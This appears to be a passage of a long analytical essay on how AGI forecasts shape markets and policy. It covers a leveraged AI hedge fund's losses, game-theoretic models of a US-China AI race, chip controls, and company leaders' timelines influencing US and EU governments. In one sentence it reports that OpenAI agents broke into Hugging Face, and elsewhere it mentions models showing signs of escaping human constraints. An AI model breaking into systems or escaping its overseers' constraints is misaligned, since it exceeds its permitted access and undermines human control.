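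Published figures for the fund's size vary widely because they measure different things. *Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, 2026), a German article, describes a 92% collapse in the fund's value between June and September, but that figure comes from 13F filings, the quarterly lists of US-listed securities that large investors must disclose. These filings leave out short positions, private investments and shares listed only abroad, such as SK Hynix's in Korea. The drop mainly reflects the sale to Citadel.

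| Amount | Date | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1.5 billion | October 2025 | Money under management | Fortune |
| $5.5 billion | Filed February 2026 | Disclosed US holdings | Goldman |
| $20.24 billion | End of June 2026 | Disclosed US holdings | Klotter |
| $45 billion | July 1, 2026 | Net asset value: everything owned minus debts | Kim |
| About $10 billion | After the sale | What remained, mostly private investments | Roytburg |
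| $1.58 billion | End of September 2026 | Disclosed US holdings | Klotter |

Even the comparable figures do not quite match. A 67% loss on $45 billion would leave about $15 billion, so either investors withdrew money or one of the reports is inexact.

### Reflexivity and the run on the fund

In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros called the way prices and beliefs influence each other "reflexivity". A share price is usually thought to reflect a company's prospects. Soros argued that the price can also change those prospects, which then seem to justify the price.

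One of his examples was the American conglomerates of the 1960s. Suppose a conglomerate has 100 shares, earns $100 a year, and trades at $30 a share because investors expect fast growth. It buys a dull company that earns $50 a year and costs $500, paying with about 17 new shares. The combined company earns $150 on about 117 shares, or $1.29 a share instead of $1. Earnings per share have grown by 29%, although neither business has improved. Investors see the growth they expected and may pay even more for the shares, which makes the next purchase easier. The process reverses when investors stop expecting growth.

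Aschenbrenner described a similar process in the essay. He wrote that if AI revenue rose fast enough, investors would raise their forecasts for the largest technology companies, share prices would rise, and the companies would be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more on AI. He also hinted that the shares of chip companies were still far too cheap. Anyone who bought those shares because of the hint would have helped start the process he described.

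In his July letter, Aschenbrenner compared the fund's troubles to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison fits well because each lender, like the depositors at Merton's bank, had reason to demand its money before the others did, and each forced sale made the remaining loans less safe. The rebound after the sale also suggests that prices had fallen further than the companies' prospects justified. But unlike Merton's depositors, who lost their savings when the bank failed, the fund's rivals stood to profit if it had to sell, so they had a reason to start the run as well as to join it. Merton's bank was also sound, while Aschenbrenner had borrowed so much that an ordinary bad month could threaten the fund.

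The clearest self-fulfilling forecast in this episode was therefore the traders' prediction that the fund would have to sell, not a forecast about AGI. By acting on their prediction, the traders helped make it true.

### From share prices to data centres

A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk, told Fortune that "at the level of Leopold's fund, you're meaningfully providing capital". That is doubtful for most of what the fund bought. When it buys existing shares in Bloom Energy, the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. The purchase can hasten AI only if it raises the share price and the higher price leads to more construction.

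A single buyer has little effect on Microsoft's share price but can move that of a small data centre company. The higher price helps pay for construction only if the company uses it to raise money. If the company is worth $5 billion and sells $1 billion of new shares, the new owners get a sixth of it. If it is worth $10 billion, they get only an eleventh, so the existing owners give up less for the same money. Lenders may also offer better terms to a company with a high share price. Cheaper capital matters more to the smaller builders that Aschenbrenner favoured than to Microsoft or Alphabet, which can pay for much of their construction from profits.

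The company must then turn the money into working computers. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said memory chips, land, power and construction workers were in short supply, and he thought the industry would struggle to do much more than double each year. With supplies that tight, some of the extra money only raises prices.

Even a generous estimate of the fund's effect is tiny. Suppose it led to an extra $5 billion of construction in a year when the industry spent $500 billion, giving the industry 1% more compute. If compute is growing fourfold a year, any milestone would arrive less than three days sooner. The fund's peak size of $45 billion overstates its influence, because most of that was profit. If investors added no money during 2026, the fund started the year with only about $8 billion.

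The stake in Anthropic may be an exception. If the fund bought its shares from Anthropic, the money went directly to a company building advanced AI, but if it bought them from an employee or an earlier investor, Anthropic received nothing. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts the stake at about $5 billion in November 2026. The fund probably paid much less, since Anthropic's value had risen steeply.

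The essay could have had a larger effect than the fund by changing how much others spent. If it had persuaded the whole industry to spend 10% more, a milestone would arrive about 25 days sooner. But an AI governance specialist told Fortune that the essay's ideas were "already common wisdom" inside the leading laboratories, which were making the largest purchases. The essay probably had more effect on outsiders, including the national security officials who passed it around.

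### What the losses mean for the forecast

The fund nearly failed because of its borrowing. A fund whose shares are worth four times its capital loses everything if they fall by 25%, even if they triple the following year. Aschenbrenner needed to be right about share prices every month, but his forecast only covered what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Even after July's losses, Kim points out, several of his main stock picks were still up well over 100% on average for the year, so the fund would have had an excellent year without the loans.

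Investors were worried about profits and the cost of borrowing, and either can disappoint them while models improve quickly, so the fall in AI shares did not show that AI progress had slowed. In the same week, Microsoft reported that revenue from Azure, its cloud business, had grown by 43% and that customers still wanted more computing than it could supply. Those results cover the months before the rout, so they make a collapse in demand an unlikely cause, but they cannot show whether the rout did any harm.

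For the same reason, the 439% gain was poor evidence for AGI by 2027. Memory-chip makers prosper whenever companies build data centres, and they would prosper for a time even if those companies were mistaken about AGI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that Aschenbrenner made a new $400 million bet a week after the sale to Citadel. By the end of September the fund held over $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian data centre company whose shares fell by 58% in October. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that the fund may have sold before the fall, so its reported 80% gain for the year is reliable only up to the end of July. In November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch with banks and investors and considering borrowing again.

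The October sell-off could affect AI development if it lasts. Investors had begun to question how data centre companies would finance their debts, and a small builder whose shares have halved may be unable to raise money for its next site. The resulting delay would affect the models of 2028 or later, not those of 2026, which run on computers that companies ordered long before.

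## Forecasts of an AI race between the United States and China

Aschenbrenner also predicted in his essay that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and compete for it, and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. His date for AGI can come true only if researchers find a way to build it, but two governments that expect a race can make that forecast true by racing. Merton made the same point in 1948 about nations that arm because they expect a war.

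### How expecting a race can start one

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing to build AGI. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same ones.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The race can be modeled as an assurance game, in which each government prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a government's payoff is 4 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If q is the probability that the rival shows restraint, the expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 2 + q from racing, so restraint is better only if q is above two thirds. A government that puts q at 75% expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it shows restraint. If a forecast lowers its estimate to 60%, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing,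 so it races. Its rival then does better by racing too, and the forecast appears to have been right. A forecast of mutual restraint would also have come true if both governments had believed it, and each would have received 4 instead of 2.

If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q from restraint for any value of q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. No forecast of the rival's behaviour can start or prevent the race. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance was considering a pause in AI development and asked whether China would pause too. The answer mattered only if the two countries were in something like an assurance game.

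### Which game fits

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, models each country's choice of whether to race using four numbers. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country races, the restrained one wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI. A country that races against a restrained rival therefore gains g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and an assurance game if c is greater.

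Their payoffs also determine how much each country must trust the other for restraint to be its best choice. If its rival races, a country bears the cost c whether or not it races too. Restraint is therefore best only if the rival restrains itself with a probability above g/c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, which makes g 16. If c is 24, the threshold is two thirds, as in the first example. If c is 144, it is one in nine. If c is below 16, racing is better even if the rival is certain to restrain itself.

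Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would put both countries in great danger. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, a rival might go to war to stop the project. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. With the payoffs in their example, a country does best to hold back if the probability that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect, and a forecast would start a race only if it convinced a country that the probability was below that threshold.

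This argument works only if governments see the danger. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A forecast that lowered the 20% risk to 5% would reverse the decision. So would one that raised the risk of losing control to 30%, as long as it did not also make China seem more likely to build superintelligence.

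*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. A government that sees little danger will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true danger is enormous.

Forecasts of danger can therefore change the game itself, and so can dates. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any year, and until then each country earns a return on its ordinary AI research. Restraint remains the best reply to restraint if

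h/(1 − h) × (g − c) < r,

where h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year and r is how much more a year of restraint earns than a year of racing. Abraham and colleagues list a distant AGI among the conditions that make restraint easier. By their own formula, this is true only if g is greater than c. For example, if g is 16, c is 10 and r is 1, restraint is stable when h is 5%, because the left side is about 0.3. If a forecast raises h to 20%, the left side becomes 1.5 and restraint breaks down.

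The effect reverses if c is 22 and racing earns 1 more each year than restraint, perhaps because it produces better products to sell. When h is 5%, the countries race for the extra income. When h is 20%, the danger outweighs that income and restraint becomes stable. A short timeline therefore encourages racing if governments see AGI mainly as a prize, and restraint if they see it mainly as a threat.

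*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Countries are more inclined to race if they are certain that superintelligence is possible, and more inclined to pause if they fear losing control of it. Depending on the payoffs, both countries race, both pause, or the leader pauses while the other tries to overtake it. There is also a fourth case, called Trust, which is the only one in which the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Racing is most tempting when the countries are almost level, so a forecast that China is catching up can do as much harm as a forecast that it is racing. Roussel and colleagues see little room for a mutual pause at present, but expect more as people become more worried about AI.

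### Race talk and real rivalry

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the risks of both talking about a race and having one, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. The researcher Heather Roff argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that competition across whole economies is not an arms race, and that describing it in military terms could lead to policies that make war more likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also warned that talk of an arms race was creating new risks.

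Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, writing that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

The usual reply is that the rivalry came first, and this is true of competition for markets, talent and weapons. In 2017, China's State Council announced that the country would become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles took notice at once. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that talk of a race reflected "real shifts in strategy". But this does not establish that China was trying to build AGI first, which is a much narrower claim. Two countries can compete for decades over AI in factories and armies without either hurrying to build a system it may be unable to control.

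American companies were using the race story well before most politicians had heard of AGI. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models said it would let China take the lead. These companies would have opposed regulation anyway, but competition with China gave them a good argument against it, and a good argument can decide a close vote.

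Much of this history comes from one group of researchers. The Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 19, 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, the report defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is close to superintelligence, so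 it is unclear when the program would have reached its goal.

The report is 793 pages long and mentions AGI only a handful of times. It gives no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, but one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was. The chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues more generally that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. That argument doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive or on whether China has a programme to build it.

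Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) he had said to colleagues that they should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. This is prudent if falling behind is the only danger. But in the assurance game, a government that always assumes the worst about its rival always races, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

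Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner or a date for AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay had come out five months before the report, and national security officials had passed it around. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Fortune that when he read it, he imagined "some general or national security person" deciding that it required action. The essay may well have influenced the commissioners, but the only evidence is that the two documents are similar and appeared close together. Altman had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project since 2015, years before the essay came out.

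The Commission can only advise. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for racing to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on US military or industrial policy, and that most politicians just wanted a general lead in technology. The commissioners were still promoting their report to lawmakers when Axios interviewed them in February 2025. By then, DeepSeek had released R1, the cheap model that briefly frightened investors. Vice chair Randall Schriver thought the timing was "really quite helpful". R1 showed what a Chinese laboratory could already do, so the alarm that followed is poor evidence that the Commission's forecast had persuaded anyone.

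The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission later studied a different kind of competition in *Two Loops* (2026), which warns that China's factories can use open AI models to collect valuable industrial data. Because these models need less computing power, chip restrictions may not remove the advantage.

### Chip controls and the date of AGI

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department justified the restrictions by pointing to human rights abuses and the threat from China's armed forces, including their nuclear weapons and faster military decisions. It did not cite a date for AGI, but Transformer reports that worry about AGI was part of the motive. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging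 Technology, a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

The controls came several weeks before ChatGPT. According to the same article, key officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, when the idea spread in Washington that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate the world permanently. Forecasts of AGI may therefore have influenced some of the people who designed the first controls, but they probably mattered more when the administration later tightened the controls. By January 2025, administration officials said they had planned every move to keep China from building AGI first, according to Axios reporters quoted in the article.

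The case for chip controls depends on when AGI will arrive. The controls slow China at first, but they also give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips. If AGI is three years away, the delay could decide who gets it first. If it is twenty years away, China will probably have good chips long before then, and American firms will have lost a large market for nothing.

The disagreement in Washington has partly followed this logic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter controls to stop China from getting "powerful AI first". David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser, preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Another Trump adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China with conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign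 that the United States has not consistently been racing either. Nvidia wanted the sales regardless of when AGI might arrive, so longer timelines alone cannot explain the policy change.

Chip controls make China less likely to reach AGI first, so a forecast of a Chinese victory becomes less likely to come true if it prompts them. But the controls make a forecast of a race more likely to come true, because a country that cannot buy chips from its rival has less reason to expect restraint. They probably have a smaller effect on when anyone reaches AGI, since other buyers want the chips that China cannot buy.

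### What Beijing was pursuing

Chinese policy in 2024 and 2025 gave little public sign of a race to AGI. The country's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. As Transformer notes, it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, similarly contrasts China's long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

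Chinese companies were more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba all said they wanted to build AGI. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba planned to invest more than Zhipu had raised. Roussel and colleagues mention that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. But four large American companies were on course to spend several times as much on AI in 2025 alone. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubted the American method. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute in Beijing devoted to general AI, thinks AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, and doubts that larger language models will produce it.

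A government racing in secret would not say so in its published plans, but it would need enormous data centres, and Katzke and Futerman point out that other countries could easily see these being built. Transformer reports no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI programme would require.

It is harder to tell whether Beijing chose not to race or was unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the main reason China has not raced, it might start once it has enough chips, whatever Americans predict. American companies were also racing one another, and would have done so even if China had no AI industry.

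Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race affected the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan whose first line announced a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one second-hand remark, but it describes the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared.

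### What changed in 2026

In its new five-year plan, published in March 2026, China mentioned general AI only to say that the country would "explore development paths" towards it. The country was still short of computing power. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Even if its capacity grew fourfold each year, the site would need almost two years to match Colossus 2's present capacity. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

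Chinese companies have responded by using more domestic chips. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. The American controls are enough to explain this, since a company that cannot rely on buying foreign chips needs domestic ones whether or not it expects AGI.

On October 16, China proposed export controls covering 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft also resembles the American controls, and protecting valuable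 technology is an ordinary aim of trade policy. A government that expected its best models to bring it lasting dominance would be very unlikely to make open-source exports easier.

The clearest change came in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning about existing models is a response to things AI had visibly done, such as in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The warning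 about an intelligence explosion is a forecast that Western researchers had been making for decades.

If the Chinese government believed the essay, it would put a higher value on c in the RAND model, which would make restraint more attractive to it. The United States would benefit from knowing about this change, but American officials might not believe it had happened. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists earlier in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of a campaign group funded by Meta said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda effort to stop Americans from building data centres. People who dismiss Chinese warnings as propaganda will expect China to keep racing even if its leaders become very worried.

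## Company leaders' dates and the governments that acted on them

Governments learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that build it. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, explained why in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). The US Defense Department had paid for the early work on nuclear weapons, radar, GPS and the internet, so officials understood these technologies from the inside, but private companies paid for modern AI. Officials who want to know when much more powerful systems will arrive therefore depend heavily on people like Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose companies sell AI.

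### Anthropic's advice to the White House

Early in 2025, the White House science office asked the public for ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 with a forecast of "powerful AI". It defined this as a system that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an office worker does, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

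Anthropic told the White House in an official letter that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029, and that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the summary on its website, the company wrote that it expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027", which turned the letter's earliest plausible date into the expected date.

Anthropic's requests depended on the date. It projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of electricity by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by then. That much power would not be needed so soon if the technology were due in 2040. Anthropic also wanted the government to keep its AI testing office, use more AI itself and tighten chip export controls.

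The administration published its plan in July. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own and praised the faster permits for data centres and power, but it still wanted stricter export controls and transparency rules for developers. The administration had accepted mainly what it already favoured. Anthropic's letter had congratulated President Trump on making energy a priority from the first day, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan is therefore weak evidence that a date of 2027 changed anyone's mind.

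### "Next year" in Brussels

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and budgets, told an AI summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On May 20, she told a conference on the EU budget that officials negotiating the current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She then used "we" where she had said "some" in February: "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

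The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the estimate. About three months later, the Commission replied that the estimate came from its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited four people: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

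On November 10, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), named the three company heads and called their predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". It left out Bengio, the only person on the Commission's list who did not run a company with a product to promote. The signatories also wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. Within a week, more than 200 people had signed.

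In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson said the sentence was not a forecast of human-level AI next year, only an observation that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This explanation fits the rest of the speech, in which von der Leyen later said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, but it fits the words "we expect" less well. The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT.

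### The claim and the letter in December 2026

Von der Leyen's "next year" was 2026. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to test clearly, but in mathematics AI did more than approach it. By September 2026, AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

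Everyday research work is harder for AI than these results suggest. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Von der Leyen's sentence has held up well if it meant that AI would come close to human reasoning. Some of her critics took it to mean that AI would match people at everything, which would have been wrong.

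The scientists were right about procedure, because a regulator should check a forecast from the companies it regulates before using it, and should say whose forecast it is. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* summarises the letter as also arguing that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That argument was weaker, because the evaluation group METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially. Those data did not establish that human-level reasoning would arrive in 2026, but they were a reason to expect rapid progress.

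Independent scientific opinion might have misled von der Leyen more than the company heads did. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. The company heads were much closer on this subject, despite their financial interest in short timelines.

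### What changed in Europe

Von der Leyen mentioned AI to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its current budget in advance, and less than 4% was available for surprises. Her other examples included the pandemic, floods and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In July 2025, the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which she called "more flexible" (*Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*). Euronews (2025) attributed the proposal's shape largely to the experience of her first term. Her case would have been almost as strong without the sentence about AI, so the forecast probably had little effect on the budget.

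The forecast in von der Leyen's budget speech cannot have caused the EU's largest AI investment plan either, because she had announced the €200 billion programme in Paris three months earlier. The weaker forecast in her Paris speech might have helped to justify the programme, but she spent much more of that speech on getting existing industries to use AI, which she said should be Europe's focus. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total.

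Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the forecasts did shape policy. Their best evidence is that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". This shows that the idea had reached an official plan, though the Commission might have planned the same spending without it. Their example of a €7 million AI tool for Commission staff is less convincing, because the Commission could want a chatbot without expecting AGI.

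The Commission reacted faster to things that AI had already done. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on July 31 that the Commission was adding 38 people, just after that month's incidents with AI agents. No comparable change followed the budget speech.

### American advisers before and after GPT-5

Buchanan told Ezra Klein in March 2025 that "extraordinarily capable" AI was quite likely during Trump's presidency. He said he had seen clear trend lines while at the White House, when he had no company to promote. Although the episode was titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he did not know whether, within about four years, a system would be able to do almost any cognitive task a person can.

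Klein said that people from AI laboratories and from government had been telling him, independently of each other, that AGI was two or three years away. But they were watching the same models improve, and some of them had worked together on policy, so their forecasts were not separate pieces of evidence.

Buchanan's colleagues had acted on their expectations. Biden's government had ordered companies to test powerful models and share the results, and in October 2024 it issued a memorandum on AI and national security. It also had reasons that didn't depend on those expectations, since even much weaker AI could help analysts study satellite photographs or help hackers break into computer systems. Trump revoked the testing order on January 20, 2025. In February, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would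 win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Within days, David Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He argued that an AI that rapidly improved itself would have left its competitors behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He added that this could change. His colleague Sriram Krishnan was less cautious and considered the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproved.

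Even Altman, who wrote in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, was saying by August that the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*).

Sacks had a reasonable argument against forecasts in which one company suddenly pulls ahead. But five companies can stay level while all of them advance quickly, so their close scores were weak evidence of how far away AGI was. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* objected at the time that progress was still fast, and predicted that policymakers would now feel less need to prepare.

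The administration had opposed regulation since January, before GPT-5 was released, so GPT-5 cannot be the reason for that opposition. Officials used the model as a new argument for an existing policy, much as DARPA's director had used Japan's computer project to argue for money he already wanted. The argument may still have mattered, because a forecast that AGI is far away can also be self-defeating. If such a forecast leads a government not to restrict AI companies, they can move faster and AGI arrives sooner than it would have under stricter rules.

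### Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington. About 50 companies had access, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend it to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI soon agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their models early, and the Trump administration, which had abolished Biden's testing rules, was considering its own.

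Lobbying determined how strong those rules were. Drafts of an executive order had asked for 90 days' access to new models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump was due to sign on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on June 2 asked for 30 days, and companies could refuse. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, with securing both concessions. The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

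Within two weeks, the government took the firmer step of imposing controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic halted access to them. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission had complained that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had only just obtained access to the earlier Mythos model, under an agreement it confirmed on June 1 (PPC Land (2026)).

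Anthropic had told the same administration in March 2025 that it expected dramatic advances in AI's cyber abilities within two to four years. That forecast produced little visible action in 13 months, but an executive order followed about two months after the ability existed. This is an unusually good comparison between a forecast and a demonstration because the company, the government and the danger were the same in both cases.

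The demonstration was more persuasive partly because officials could check it. The National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, so the government did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. The danger was also immediate, and a politician who ignored it could expect to be blamed. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, mentions another change, growing public anger about data centres, which made an openly pro-industry policy politically riskier.

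Earlier forecasts probably made the response quicker. The office that now examines new models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when models had far fewer dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration kept the office, as Anthropic had recommended, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If nobody had expected dangerous models, the government might have had to set up a testing office after the first one appeared.

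### What a builder's forecast contains

A company leader's date for advanced AI is part forecast, part plan and part sales pitch. The forecast is better informed than an outsider's, because the leader has seen unreleased models and knows how many chips are on order and which experiments have failed. But listeners cannot tell how much of the date comes from this private knowledge, how much from the plan and how much from the sales pitch.

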